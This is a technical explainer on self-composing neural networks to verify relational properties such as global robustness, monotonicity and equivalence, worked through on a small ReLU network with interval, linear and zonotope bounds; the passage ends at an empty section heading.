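# Self-composition of neural networks and its loss of precision

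## Relational properties and bound propagation

Self-composition is a technique for proving that two runs of a neural network relate to each other in a required way, for example that similar inputs always produce similar outputs. It places two copies of the network side by side and treats them as one larger network. A verifier is a program that tries to prove that a network meets a specification on every input in some region. With self-composition, a verifier built to check properties of a single run can also check properties of a pair of runs. The translation is exact, but the fastest verifiers work with estimates, and on the larger network their estimates of how far two outputs can differ are often too wide to be useful.

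The networks in question are feed-forward ReLU networks. Such a network computes its output in layers. Each layer takes the vector of numbers from the layer before, multiplies it by a weight matrix W, adds a bias vector b, and applies the function ReLU(s) = max(0, s) to every entry:

x⁽ⁱ⁾ = ReLU(W⁽ⁱ⁾x⁽ⁱ⁻¹⁾ + b⁽ⁱ⁾)

Here x⁽⁰⁾ is the input, each entry of a later vector is a neuron, and the last layer usually omits the ReLU. Since ReLU consists of two straight pieces, the whole network is piecewise linear. In any region of inputs where no neuron's input changes sign, the network's output is a linear function of its input plus a constant.

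### One run and two runs

Most verification concerns one run at a time. *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (Liu, Strong and colleagues, 2020) defines the standard problem as checking that if the input x lies in a set X, then the output f(x) lies in a set Y. The usual example is local robustness, where one picks a reference input x₀, such as a photograph, and tries to prove that every input within a small distance ε of x₀ receives the same label.

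The property also has a numerical form, in which every input within ε of x₀ must give outputs within some δ of those at x₀. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Proving the Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks*, checked this form with ε = 0.018 at five arbitrary inputs of a network from ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for aircraft. The largest possible change in any output was below 0.01 at three of the inputs, between 0.01 and 0.02 at another, and between 0.02 and 0.03 at the last, so a result at one input is a poor guide to the result at another.

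Checks around known inputs have a more practical limitation in control systems. Wang, Huang and Zhu (2022) point out in *Efficient Global Robustness Certification of Neural Networks via Interleaving Twin-Network Encoding* that a guarantee about the next three seconds of driving has to cover inputs that have not yet arrived, which these checks cannot do. Running a new check on each input as it arrives is too slow for most practical systems.

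Global robustness removes the reference input. A network f is globally robust on a domain D, for given ε and δ, if

for all x and x′ in D: ‖x − x′‖∞ ≤ ε implies |f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ δ

where ‖x − x′‖∞ is the largest difference in any single coordinate. For a network with several outputs, the condition applies to each output in turn. Fukuda, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks*, use the letters this way round. Katz and colleagues and Wang and colleagues swap them, with δ for the inputs and ε for the outputs, which matters when one compares published figures.

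The local definition compares outputs with a fixed number, f(x₀), so it only requires the outputs over a small box to stay between f(x₀) − δ and f(x₀) + δ. A bound on the output range can settle that. In the global definition, x and x′ both vary over all of D, so the reference value f(x′) varies too. Knowing the range of f over D is then little help, because a function with range [0, 2] may rise from 0 to 2 gradually or almost at once.

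A relational property compares two or more runs of a network, or runs of two different networks. Relational properties are also called hyperproperties, or 2-safety properties when a violation consists of a pair of runs. Global robustness is one example. Another is equivalence checking, which bounds the difference between the outputs of two networks, such as an original and its pruned version, on the same input. *Verifying Global Two-Safety Properties in Neural Networks with Confidence* (Athavale, Bartocci and colleagues, 2024) also treats fairness as a relational property, which requires that two people who differ in a sensitive attribute but are otherwise similar receive the same decision.

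Practically no useful classifier gives the same label to every pair of nearby inputs, because inputs on opposite sides of a decision boundary can be arbitrarily close together. Athavale and colleagues' definition for classifiers therefore requires the same label only when the network classifies at least one of the two inputs with high confidence. The numerical definition above needs no such condition, since an output can change gradually across a boundary.

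Researchers have considered relational properties for about as long as modern network verification has existed. *Reluplex* (2017), which introduced the solver of the same name, already stated global robustness for ReLU networks, but reported proofs only for small networks. Katz and colleagues put the solver's limit at several hundred neurons for local robustness and a few dozen for global robustness. Part of the reason is that the global query needs a second copy of the network, which doubles the number of ReLUs. Standard file formats were slower to support relational properties. VNN-COMP, the field's annual competition, writes its properties in a language called VNN-LIB, whose first version could not express a property that applies the same network more than once. Version 2.0, which appeared only in 2026, accepts several networks in one specification, according to Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues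 (2026) in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*.

### A network small enough to solve by hand

Athavale, Teuber and colleagues (2026), in *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs*, illustrate their method on a network with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each between 0 and 1. It has two hidden neurons, h₁ and h₂, one output and no biases:

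h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂)

h₂ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂)

f(x₁, x₂) = h₁ + h₂

The input (0.5, 0.5), for instance, gives h₁ = 1, h₂ = 0 and an output of 1.

An exact formula for f is easy to find. The sum x₁ + x₂ is never negative on this domain, so h₁ is simply x₁ + x₂. The second neuron equals x₁ − x₂ when x₁ is the larger input and 0 otherwise. Adding the two gives x₁ + x₂ in one case and 2x₁ in the other, and the correct case is always the larger of the two expressions:

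f(x₁, x₂) = max(x₁ + x₂, 2x₁)

The smallest output is 0, at (0, 0). Neither expression can exceed 2, and f reaches 2 whenever x₁ = 1. The true output range is therefore [0, 2].

The formula also determines the network's global robustness. If each coordinate changes by at most ε, then x₁ + x₂ changes by at most 2ε, and so does 2x₁. The maximum of two quantities cannot change by more than the larger of their two changes, so the outputs differ by at most 2ε. For ε = 0.1, this limit is 0.2, and the inputs (0.5, 0.2) and (0.6, 0.2) reach it, with outputs of 1.0 and 1.2. The network is therefore globally robust at ε = 0.1 for δ = 0.2 and for no smaller δ.

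### Interval bounds on one run

Nobody can write down such a formula for a network with thousands of neurons, so bound propagation instead starts from bounds on the input and computes guaranteed lower and upper bounds on every neuron, layer by layer, up to the output. *Affine-Image Propagation for Tight and Scalable Neural Network Verification* (Chiu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that these methods scale to networks with millions of neurons.

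The simplest version uses interval bounds, a pair of numbers for each neuron, and computes them with interval arithmetic. Adding [a, b] and [c, d] gives [a + c, b + d], and subtracting the second from the first gives [a − d, b − c]. ReLU turns [l, u] into [max(0, l), max(0, u)].

In the example, x₁ + x₂ lies in [0, 2] and x₁ − x₂ lies in [−1, 1]. ReLU leaves the first interval unchanged and cuts the second to [0, 1]. Adding the two intervals gives [0, 3], but the true range of the sum is [0, 2].

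The excess arises because an output of 3 would need h₁ = 2 and h₂ = 1 at the same input, but h₁ reaches 2 only at (1, 1) and h₂ reaches 1 only at (1, 0). As the inputs range over their square, the pair (x₁ + x₂, x₁ − x₂) fills a diamond of area 2. Interval arithmetic replaces the diamond with the box around it, which has area 4, and the output of 3 comes from a corner of the box that no input reaches. Chiu and colleagues call this kind of looseness geometric loss.

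### Linear bounds on one run

Linear bounds reduce that loss by writing the limits on each neuron as linear expressions in the inputs, so that terms from different neurons can cancel when they are combined. Symbolic intervals, DeepPoly, CROWN and zonotopes are all variants of this idea. A weighted sum of linear expressions is still linear, so the difficulty comes from ReLU, which is nonlinear.

Suppose the number s that enters a ReLU lies between l and u. If l ≥ 0, the output equals s. If u ≤ 0, the output is 0. In both cases the neuron is stable, and a linear expression describes it exactly. If l < 0 < u, the neuron is unstable, and no single line matches ReLU over the whole interval. Ehlers (2017), in *Formal Verification of Piece-Wise Linear Feed-Forward Neural Networks*, encloses the output d of an unstable neuron in a triangle with three linear limits:

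d ≥ 0, d ≥ s, d ≤ u(s − l)/(u − l)

The last of these is the line joining the two ends of the ReLU graph over [l, u]. The triangle is tallest at s = 0, where ReLU bends and the height is −ul/(u − l). This height is the relaxation gap, the largest vertical distance between the upper and lower limits.

Many tools keep one lower line per neuron instead of two. *Counterexample Guided Branching via Directional Relaxation Analysis in Complete Neural Network Verification* (Li, Song and Li, 2026) describes the usual choice, d ≥ αs, where α can be any number from 0 to 1 and the verifier may tune it. A single lower line can leave a wider gap than the triangle does. Setting α = u/(u − l) makes the lower line parallel to the upper one and brings the gap back to the triangle's −ul/(u − l).

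The verifier then works backwards from the output. CROWN, introduced by Zhang, Weng and colleagues (2018) in *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions*, replaces each ReLU with its upper or lower line, one layer at a time, until only the inputs remain. For an upper bound on the output, it uses the upper line if the neuron's weight is positive and the lower line if the weight is negative. For a lower bound, it does the reverse. The result is a linear function of the inputs, and the signs of its coefficients determine the corners of the input box where it reaches its maximum and minimum.

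In the example the first neuron is stable. The second is unstable, with l = −1 and u = 1, so its upper line is (x₁ − x₂ + 1)/2 and its relaxation gap is 0.5. Both hidden neurons enter the output with weight +1, which gives

f ≤ (x₁ + x₂) + (x₁ − x₂ + 1)/2 = 1.5x₁ + 0.5x₂ + 0.5

f ≥ (x₁ + x₂) + α(x₁ − x₂) = (1 + α)x₁ + (1 − α)x₂

The upper expression has its maximum, 2.5, at (1, 1). The lower expression has its minimum, 0, at (0, 0) for every α. The linear bounds are therefore [0, 2.5], and their excess is half that of the interval bounds. All of the remaining excess comes from the relaxation gap at (1, 1), where the second neuron's input is exactly at the bend.

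### Zonotopes

A zonotope reaches the same result in forward order. It writes every quantity as a centre plus multiples of error symbols, each of which can take any value in [−1, 1]. The two inputs become

x₁ = 0.5 + 0.5e₁, x₂ = 0.5 + 0.5e₂

and the numbers that enter the hidden neurons become 1 + 0.5e₁ + 0.5e₂ and 0.5e₁ − 0.5e₂. Both contain the same e₁ and e₂, and this sharing is what preserves the connection between the two neurons. To find the range of any such expression, one adds and subtracts the absolute values of its coefficients from the centre.

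An unstable ReLU adds a fresh error symbol to cover the approximation. Singh, Gehr and colleagues (2018), in *Fast and Effective Robustness Certification*, enclose the ReLU graph between two parallel lines and show that slope u/(u − l) gives the enclosure of smallest area. The new expression is the old one times that slope, plus a constant −ul/(2(u − l)), plus a new error symbol with the same number as its coefficient. For the second neuron the slope is 0.5 and the constant 0.25:

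h₂ = 0.25 + 0.25e₁ − 0.25e₂ + 0.25e₃

f = 1.25 + 0.75e₁ + 0.25e₂ + 0.25e₃

The coefficients of f add up to 1.25, so the range is again [0, 2.5]. In their walk-through of this network, Athavale, Teuber and colleagues give e₃ a coefficient of 0.5 and raise the constant to match. This enclosure is valid but wider than necessary, and it yields [0, 3], which is no better than plain intervals.

### How the region changes the bounds

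The relaxation gap shrinks as the region under analysis gets smaller. Within a radius of 0.1 around the reference input (0.5, 0.5), the difference x₁ − x₂ lies in [−0.2, 0.2] and the gap falls from 0.5 to 0.1.

| Output range | Whole domain | Within 0.1 of (0.5, 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| True | [0, 2] | [0.8, 1.2] |
| Interval bounds | [0, 3] | [0.8, 1.4] |
| Linear bounds | [0, 2.5] | [0.8, 1.3] |

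The gap disappears around (0.7, 0.3), where x₁ − x₂ lies in [0.2, 0.6]. The second neuron is therefore stable, and linear bounds give the exact range [1.2, 1.6]. Interval bounds still give [1.0, 1.8] because they don't track the dependence between the two neurons, even when both are stable.

Local robustness is easier to prove because a small box around one input leaves many neurons stable. Global robustness covers a large input domain, over which fewer neurons keep a constant sign, and Katz and colleagues give this as the main reason why it is so much harder to prove.

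### Soundness, completeness and splitting

A verifier is sound if every property it reports as holding does hold. Bound propagation is sound because the true outputs always lie inside the computed bounds. Liu and colleagues call a verifier complete if it never returns "unknown" and reports a violation only where one exists. Bound propagation on its own is not complete. The example's output never exceeds 2.2, but an upper bound of 2.5 cannot prove this.

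The verifier can close such gaps by splitting the input region, or the possible signs of a neuron's input, into cases and bounding each case separately. In the example, one split is enough. The output is 2x₁ where x₁ ≥ x₂ and x₁ + x₂ where x₁ < x₂, and neither exceeds 2. However, a network with n unstable neurons can require up to 2ⁿ cases. The underlying problem is NP-complete, so no known polynomial-time method solves every instance.

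Practical tools split only where the bounds are inconclusive, a strategy called branch and bound. α,β-CROWN, the winner of VNN-COMP 2026, combines branch and bound with linear bound propagation on graphics processors. Chiu and colleagues observe that such refinements work well for small perturbations but usually lose their effect as the perturbation radius grows, because the number of unstable neurons rises quickly and the linear bounds on each one loosen.

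## Building one network out of two copies

A composed network, or product network, runs two copies of f at once, one on x and the other on x′. Its input is the concatenation (x, x′), which has 2n entries if f takes n. In every layer, the first half of the neurons processes x and the second half processes x′.

The copies must not influence each other, so all weights between them are zero. If layer i of f has weights W⁽ⁱ⁾ and biases b⁽ⁱ⁾, the matching layer of the composed network has

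Ŵ⁽ⁱ⁾ = [ W⁽ⁱ⁾  0 ; 0  W⁽ⁱ⁾ ], b̂⁽ⁱ⁾ = (b⁽ⁱ⁾, b⁽ⁱ⁾)

Here the semicolon separates the upper row of blocks from the lower row, and each 0 stands for a block of zeros. A matrix of this form is block-diagonal. ReLU needs no adjustment because it acts on every entry separately. A final layer with weights [ I  −I ], where I is the identity matrix, subtracts the second copy's outputs from the first copy's:

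g(x, x′) = f(x) − f(x′)

If f ends in a layer without ReLU, as most networks do, the subtraction merges with that layer. The merged layer has the weights [ W  −W ], where W is the last weight matrix of f, and the two bias vectors cancel. The composed network is then twice as wide as f and has the same depth.

### Why the translation is exact

The formula for g holds for every pair of inputs, by induction on the layers. At the input, the upper half of the composed network holds x and the lower half holds x′. Suppose that after layer i − 1 the upper half holds the values f computes from x, and the lower half holds the values f computes from x′. Multiplying by Ŵ⁽ⁱ⁾, adding b̂⁽ⁱ⁾ and taking the ReLU applies layer i of f to each half separately, so both halves are still correct after layer i. Both are therefore correct at the output, where the last layer subtracts one from the other.

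Let C be the set of input pairs that satisfy the coupling constraint, the condition that ties the two inputs together:

C = {(x, x′) : x and x′ lie in D, and ‖x − x′‖∞ ≤ ε}

Then f is globally robust on D, for given ε and δ, if and only if

for all (x, x′) in C: −δ ≤ g(x, x′) ≤ δ

Both statements cover the same pairs, and for each pair |g(x, x′)| equals |f(x) − f(x′)|, so one holds exactly when the other does. The second statement has the standard form for a single run. A verifier that proves it has also proved global robustness for f. If the verifier finds a violation, the two halves of the violating input are nearby inputs whose outputs under f differ by more than δ.

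Checking one side of the inequality is enough, because swapping x and x′ changes the sign of g and C contains each pair in both orders. An upper bound of δ on g over C therefore implies a lower bound of −δ, and the smallest δ for which f is globally robust is the maximum of g over C.

### The matrices for the example network

With h₁′ and h₂′ as the hidden neurons of the second copy, the first layer of the composed network has these weights:

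| | x₁ | x₂ | x₁′ | x₂′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| h₁ | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| h₂ | 1 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| h₁′ | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| h₂′ | 0 | 0 | 1 | −1 |

The merged last layer has the weights (1, 1, −1, −1), so

g = h₁ + h₂ − h₁′ − h₂′

For x = (0.6, 0.2) and x′ = (0.5, 0.2), the pair that reaches the limit at ε = 0.1, the four hidden neurons have the values 0.8, 0.4, 0.7 and 0.3, so g = 0.2.

The domain of g is the four-dimensional box in which every coordinate lies between 0 and 1. The coupling constraint keeps only the points where x₁ differs from x₁′, and x₂ from x₂′, by at most 0.1. In each coordinate, 19% of all pairs of values are that close, so C fills 0.19², or about 3.6%, of the box. The translation is exact only if the verifier enforces this constraint. The bound of 0.2 is false over the whole box, which includes the pair (1, 1) and (0, 0), whose outputs differ by 2.

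The coupling constraint is also the only connection between the copies before the final subtraction, since no weight links a neuron in one copy to a neuron in the other.

### More than two copies

A property that compares k runs needs k copies of f. The composed network has k times as many inputs, neurons and non-zero weights as f. Its weight matrices have k² times as many entries, but all entries outside the k diagonal blocks are zero, so a program that stores only those blocks needs only k times the storage.

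The worst-case number of cases grows much faster. If f has r unstable neurons over its domain, one copy has at most 2ʳ cases and k copies have at most 2ᵏʳ. With r = 20, these limits are about a million for one copy and about a trillion for two. The example has one unstable neuron per copy, so it has at most four cases.

### Properties that need both outputs

In Athavale and colleagues' 2024 definition of self-composition, the composed network maps (x, x′) to the pair (f(x), f(x′)), without the subtraction. If f is a graph with nodes V and edges E, the composed network has nodes V ∪ V′ and edges E ∪ E′, where V′ and E′ are second copies of V and E. A violation is a pair of traces, each listing the value of every neuron in one run. Since the network is deterministic, the input determines the whole trace, so a statement about all pairs of traces is a statement about all pairs of inputs.

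Keeping both outputs matters for classifiers because the difference between two score vectors does not determine whether the labels agree. Suppose a network with two classes gives the scores (5, 1) to one input and (4, 2) to another. The difference is (1, −1), and both inputs receive the first label. The scores (2, 1) and (1, 2) also differ by (1, −1), but their labels disagree. Athavale and colleagues' robustness condition also depends on the confidence of one of the runs, which cannot be recovered from the difference. For such properties, the last layer of the composed network has to compute something other than a difference.

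The exactness argument does not change. As long as the composed network reproduces both runs, any condition on the two inputs and two outputs holds for f exactly when it holds for the composed network.

### Origin in program verification

The technique comes from computer security. Barthe, D'Argenio and Rezk (2004), in *Secure Information Flow by Self-Composition*, studied non-interference, which means that a program's public outputs do not depend on its secret inputs. This is a property of two runs that start with the same public data and different secrets. Type systems could enforce non-interference, but they rejected many secure programs. Barthe and colleagues instead appended a copy of the program to itself and renamed every variable in the copy, so that a single run of the longer program contains two runs of the original. Non-interference then means that, in any single run of the longer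 program, if the public variables of the two copies agree at the start, they agree at the end. The assumption about the start corresponds to the coupling constraint and can be adapted to the security policy. For a program that checks a PIN, Barthe and colleagues assumed that both runs agree on whether the entered code is correct, since the program has to reveal that much.

Terauchi and Aiken (2005), in *Secure Information Flow as a Safety Problem*, found that the automatic program analysers of the time did poorly on self-composed programs. The two copies run one after the other, so an analyser needs a precise description of what the first copy computed before it can show that the second computed the same thing. Automatic analysers usually keep only an approximate description. As a remedy, Terauchi and Aiken duplicated only the parts of the program that secrets can affect. Neural networks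 are simpler in one respect, since they have no loops or branches and every run passes through the same layers in the same order. But the same difficulty arises, because bound propagation also describes each copy only approximately.

### Auxiliary networks for inputs and outputs

The composed network leaves the verifier two conditions to handle separately. The coupling constraint restricts the inputs to a region of the input box that is not itself a box. The output condition can combine many comparisons when the network is a classifier. Boetius and Leue (2023), in *Verifying Global Neural Network Specifications using Hyperproperties*, build both conditions into the network, so the verifier only has to check that a single output is never negative over a box of inputs.

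Their scheme adds a small network at each end. The first, here called gen, takes a point w from a box B and produces a pair of inputs. The second, here called score, takes the two inputs and the two outputs of f and produces one number. The whole construction is

F(w) = score(x, x′, f(x), f(x′)), where (x, x′) = gen(w)

The designer chooses gen to produce exactly the pairs that the property covers, and score to be non-negative exactly when the outputs are acceptable. The property then holds for f if and only if F(w) ≥ 0 for every w in B. Boetius and Leue state this as a theorem for any number of copies, and it follows directly from the definitions.

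Nobody trains the auxiliary networks. Their weights are set by hand, and they express the conditions exactly, using identities such as

max(a, b) = ReLU(a − b) + b

min(a, b) = −max(−a, −b)

|a| = max(a, −a)

Logical conditions translate in the same way. A minimum of several numbers is non-negative if all of them are, so it expresses "and", and a maximum expresses "or". For a classifier with scores y₁ and y₂ on the first input and y₁′ and y₂′ on the second, the condition that both inputs receive the same label becomes

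score = max( min(y₁ − y₂, y₁′ − y₂′), min(y₂ − y₁, y₂′ − y₁′) )

The scores (5, 1) and (4, 2) give 2, which is acceptable. The scores (2, 1) and (1, 2) give −1, which is a violation.

#### Global robustness

For global robustness, the box B contains an input x from the domain and a perturbation t whose coordinates each lie between −ε and ε. (Boetius and Leue write δ for the input radius and ε for the output tolerance.) The second input is x + t, except that x + t can fall outside the domain, so gen moves each coordinate that has left the domain back to the nearest edge:

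gen(x, t) = (x, clip(x + t))

score = δ − |f(x) − f(x′)|

With several outputs, score uses the largest of their differences.

This produces exactly the pairs in C. Any coupled pair (x, x′) arises from t = x′ − x, which clipping does not change. Conversely, because x is inside the domain, clipping only moves a coordinate closer to x, so it never creates a pair more than ε apart.

In the example, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.2. If x = (0.95, 0.2) and t = (0.1, 0), their sum is (1.05, 0.2), which clipping changes to (1, 0.2). The outputs are 1.9 and 2, so the score is 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.1. If x = (0.5, 0.2) and t is the same, the outputs differ by the full 0.2 and the score is 0.

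The auxiliary networks also contain ReLUs. Clipping a coordinate to the interval from 0 to 1 takes two, one for each endpoint, and an absolute value takes one. The example therefore needs four ReLUs for clipping and one for the score, in addition to the four in the two copies of f. All five extra ReLUs are unstable, so linear bounds must relax them too. The choice of input encoding therefore affects precision, even though every correct encoding describes the same set of pairs.

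#### Monotonicity

A network is monotone in one of its inputs if raising that input, with the others fixed, never lowers the output. Boetius and Leue define it the opposite way, so that raising the input must never raise the output. The example network is monotone in x₁ because its output is the larger of x₁ + x₂ and 2x₁, and both grow with x₁.

To express this, let B contain three numbers between 0 and 1: two candidate values a and b for x₁, and one shared value c for x₂. The first auxiliary network sorts the candidates, and the second subtracts the outputs:

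gen(a, b, c) = ( (min(a, b), c), (max(a, b), c) )

score = f(x′) − f(x)

For example, with a = 0.7, b = 0.3 and c = 0.4, gen produces (0.3, 0.4) and (0.7, 0.4). The outputs are 0.7 and 1.4, and the score is 0.7.

The two copies must share c. The formulas that Boetius and Leue print sort coordinate i but let every other coordinate differ between the copies, which makes the property much stronger than monotonicity. Two inputs that agree in coordinate i satisfy the ordering both ways round, so their outputs would have to be equal, which is possible only if the network's output depends on coordinate i alone. The example network fails this property, since (0.5, 0.9) and (0.5, 0.1) have the same first coordinate but outputs of 1.4 and 1.0. The theorem guarantees that the composed network matches the property as written, even if that property is the wrong one.

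#### Lipschitz continuity and fairness

Lipschitz continuity limits the change in the output to K times the change in the input. It needs no coupling constraint, so gen passes on any two inputs unchanged, and the distance between the inputs appears in the score instead:

score = K‖x − x′‖∞ − |f(x) − f(x′)|

This is why score receives the inputs as well as the outputs. The property holds for the example network with K = 2. Proving the property for some K also proves global robustness for every ε, with δ = Kε.

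Dependency fairness uses more than two copies. If a sensitive attribute has A possible values, gen takes one person's data and produces A versions that differ only in that attribute, and score checks that all A copies of f assign the same label. gen consists only of linear operations and constants, so it adds no ReLUs. Comparing the first version with each of the others in A − 1 separate two-copy queries gives the same result, apart from ties between labels. Boetius and Leue consider this property too simple a test of fairness, because a network that never receives the sensitive attribute satisfies it trivially, and withholding the attribute does not make decisions fair in practice.

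The scheme requires a verifier that accepts general computational graphs, since the inputs must bypass the copies of f to reach score. α,β-CROWN already accepted such graphs in 2023. Boetius and Leue ran no experiments, and they write that specialised methods remain necessary. They propose using the scheme to compare general verifiers with specialised ones, and to check properties for which no specialised verifier exists.

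### Two networks on one input

Equivalence checking also places two networks side by side and subtracts their outputs, but both networks receive the same input, so the composed network has n inputs instead of 2n. Its first weight matrix stacks the two networks' first weight matrices vertically, and only the later layers are block-diagonal. The input region stays a box, with no coupling constraint to handle.

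Suppose rounding changes the weight −1 in the example network to −0.9. The rounded network then computes h₂ as ReLU(x₁ − 0.9x₂). Its output exceeds the original network's by at most 0.1, a difference it reaches at (1, 1), where the outputs are 2.1 and 2. Rounding doesn't change h₁, so its two copies are identical on every input and cancel in the subtraction. In global robustness, by contrast, both hidden neurons can differ between the copies.

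The two settings differ in where the difference between the runs originates. Let W₁ and b₁ be the weights and biases of a layer in one network, W₂ and b₂ those of the matching layer in the other, and x and x′ the values that enter them. Before the ReLU, the difference between the layers is

(W₁x + b₁) − (W₂x′ + b₂) = W₁(x − x′) + (W₁ − W₂)x′ + (b₁ − b₂)

In global robustness, both copies have the same weights and biases, so only the first term remains, and the entire difference comes from the inputs. In equivalence checking, the first term is zero at the first layer, and the difference comes from the changed weights and biases. Athavale, Teuber and colleagues use this identity to carry a bound on the difference through a layer. They adapted a method for equivalence checking to global robustness and describe the changes this required as non-trivial.

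Results on equivalence checking are therefore only partial evidence about global robustness. Both settings double the number of ReLUs, and in both a verifier may approximate matching neurons separately and lose the relationship between them. If this makes the bounds too loose to be useful in equivalence checking, it is likely to do the same in global robustness. But a method that works for equivalence checking may not work for global robustness, because its success may depend on the shared input. When both networks receive the same x, their linear bounds use the same variables, and similar terms cancel when one output is subtracted from the other. With separate inputs x and x′, those terms cannot cancel unless the verifier also uses the coupling constraint.

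### Declaring several networks in a query

Under VNN-LIB 1.0, users had to merge the copies of a network into a single model file themselves before verification. *VNN-LIB 2.0* (Roy, Antony et al., 2026) gives two objections to this practice. The verified file is no longer the file that runs in deployment, and a solver cannot share bounds between the copies because it can no longer identify them as copies. Sharing would help with global robustness, where both inputs range over the same domain, so any bound on a neuron in the first copy also holds for its counterpart in the second.

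*Release of Version 2.0 of VNN-LIB standard* (Daggitt, 2025) announced the current version of the standard on 14 December 2025. A user now declares each network by name and can add one of two labels. The label "equal-to" means two declarations refer to the same model file, which suits checks of global robustness and monotonicity. "Isomorphic-to" means two networks have the same graph but may have different weights, which suits equivalence checks after retraining or rounding.

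The query describes a violation of robustness. In the example, the user declares f and an equal copy, then asserts that all four inputs lie between 0 and 1, that matching coordinates differ by at most 0.1, and that the first output exceeds the second by more than 0.2. If the solver shows that no inputs satisfy all of these assertions, the network is globally robust. The coupling constraint is written as linear inequalities and needs no auxiliary network.

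Under the new standard, a solver can report that it accepts only single-network queries. Users of such a solver must still merge the copies into one network first. Roy and colleagues expect that sharing information between copies will make solvers much more efficient, but they give no measurements.

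## Interval bounds on the composed network

The composed network reproduces both runs exactly, so any loss of precision comes from the bounds that a verifier computes on it. Interval bounds lose the most, and a pair of one-line functions is enough to show it. Paulsen, Wang and Wang (2020), in *ReluDiff*, compare f(x) = 2.1x with f′(x) = 2x for x in [−1, 1]. The difference is 0.1x, which lies in [−0.1, 0.1]. Interval arithmetic gives

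[−2.1, 2.1] − [−2, 2] = [−4.1, 4.1]

This is 41 times as wide as the true range. A difference of 4.1 would need x = 1 in one function and x = −1 in the other, but both functions receive the same x. The verifier replaces 2.1x and 2x with two intervals, which don't record that both values came from the same input.

Interval addition is exact only when the two terms vary independently, and h₁ and h₂ in the example network do not. Paulsen and colleagues, however, write that addition loses no accuracy and attribute the loss to subtraction. Subtraction does lose the most accuracy in a composed network, because the two outputs are often nearly equal and should almost cancel.

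### Why the copies become independent

Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018) make interval propagation fast by representing each box by its centre and radius (*On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*). The centre is μ, and the radius r lists half the width of the box in each coordinate. A layer with weights W and biases b moves the centre to Wμ + b and changes the radius to |W|r, where |W| contains the absolute values of the weights. ReLU then acts on the two endpoints of each interval.

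A box over both copies has centre (μ, μ′) and radius (r, r′). The weight matrix Ŵ of the composed network is block-diagonal, so |Ŵ| is too, and one layer gives

centre (Wμ + b, Wμ′ + b), radius (|W|r, |W|r′)

The upper half depends only on μ and r, and the lower half only on μ′ and r′. ReLU preserves this separation because it acts on each neuron separately. By induction over the layers, the box for the composed network is the product of the two boxes that separate single-run analyses would compute. It therefore includes every pairing of a value from one box with a value from the other.

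At the output, the two copies have intervals [l, u] and [l′, u′], and the subtraction gives

l − u′ ≤ g ≤ u − l′

The width of this interval is (u − l) + (u′ − l′), the sum of the two single-run widths. In global robustness, both inputs range over the same domain D, so the two single-run intervals coincide and the bound on |g| is u − l. A verifier can compute this bound from one copy of f, and interval propagation through the composed network does not tighten it.

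Merging the subtraction into the last layer doesn't tighten the bounds either, although Gowal and colleagues show that a similar merger does so within a single run. If two class scores in the same run both depend on a hidden neuron with weight 1, their difference has weight 0 on it, so the neuron drops out. In the composed network, h₁ and h₁′ are different neurons with weights 1 and −1, so the weights don't cancel. The merged layer [ W  −W ] has output radius |W|r + |W|r′, the same as before.

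The argument also applies to equivalence checking, even though both networks receive the same input. The first layer turns the input radius r into |W₁|r for one network and |W₂|r for the other, and from then on the box is the product of one box for each network. In the earlier rounding example, the outputs differ by at most 0.1, but both versions have the output interval [0, 3], so interval arithmetic bounds their difference by [−3, 3].

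The subtraction formula has the same weakness whichever method is used to compute the single-run ranges. Paulsen and colleagues applied it to a network with two inputs and two hidden layers of two neurons each, and to a copy with its weights rounded to whole numbers. The ranges came from ReluVal, a verifier that uses linear bounds within each network, but subtracting them still gave [−25.76, 22.93]. They point out that separate output intervals cannot even show that two identical networks agree. Subtracting [l, u] from itself gives [l − u, u − l], which is zero only when l = u.

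### A test for vacuous bounds

For the example network, the interval bound on the output difference is

[0, 3] − [0, 3] = [−3, 3]

At ε = 0.1 the true maximum is 0.2, so the bound is 15 times too large. It is also looser than the bound of 2 that holds without the coupling constraint, because the true output range is [0, 2].

This comparison gives a precise test. Let R be the spread of the network's outputs over the domain:

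R = max f − min f

A bound on |g| is vacuous if it is at least R. In the example R = 2, so a bound of 3 is vacuous and a bound of 1.9 is not. The test is lenient, since 1.9 is still 9.5 times the true maximum at ε = 0.1. For two different networks, the test compares the bound with the range of differences implied by their two true ranges. In the scalar example that range is [−4.1, 4.1], exactly what interval arithmetic returned.

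Interval bounds on the composed network always fail this test. The interval [l, u] contains every output of f, so u − l is at least R, with equality only when the single-run bounds are exact.

Finding R exactly can be as hard as verification, but a verifier can find upper and lower limits for it. Linear bounds show that the example's output lies in [0, 2.5], so R is at most 2.5 and any bound of 2.5 or more is vacuous. Running the network on (0, 0) and (1, 1) gives outputs of 0 and 2, so R is at least 2 and any bound below 2 is not vacuous.

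Some papers use the word for single-run bounds that are too wide to be useful. *Neural Network Verification for Deep Joint Source-Channel Coding* (2026) notes that intervals often become vacuous in this sense on deep networks, because at each unstable ReLU they discard the relation between the neuron's input and its output. That is a separate source of error, and a simple factorisation tells the two apart. If δ* is the true maximum of |g|, then

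(u − l)/δ* = (u − l)/R × R/δ*

On the right-hand side, (u − l)/R measures how loose the single-run bounds are, and R/δ* measures the looseness added by losing the coupling constraint. For the example at ε = 0.1, the product is 1.5 × 10 = 15. Exact single-run bounds would remove only the factor of 1.5.

A second network has a similar balance. Wang and colleagues use two inputs between −1 and 1 and compute

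h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + 0.5x₂)

h₂ = ReLU(−0.5x₁ + x₂)

f = ReLU(h₁ − h₂)

Both hidden neurons and the output have the interval [0, 1.5], so the bound on the difference is 1.5. The true output range is [0, 1.25], and at ε = 0.1 the true maximum difference is 0.2. The bound is therefore 7.5 times the true maximum. The loose output interval contributes a factor of 1.2, and the lost coupling again contributes the larger factor, 6.25.

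### Why the coupling constraint does not help

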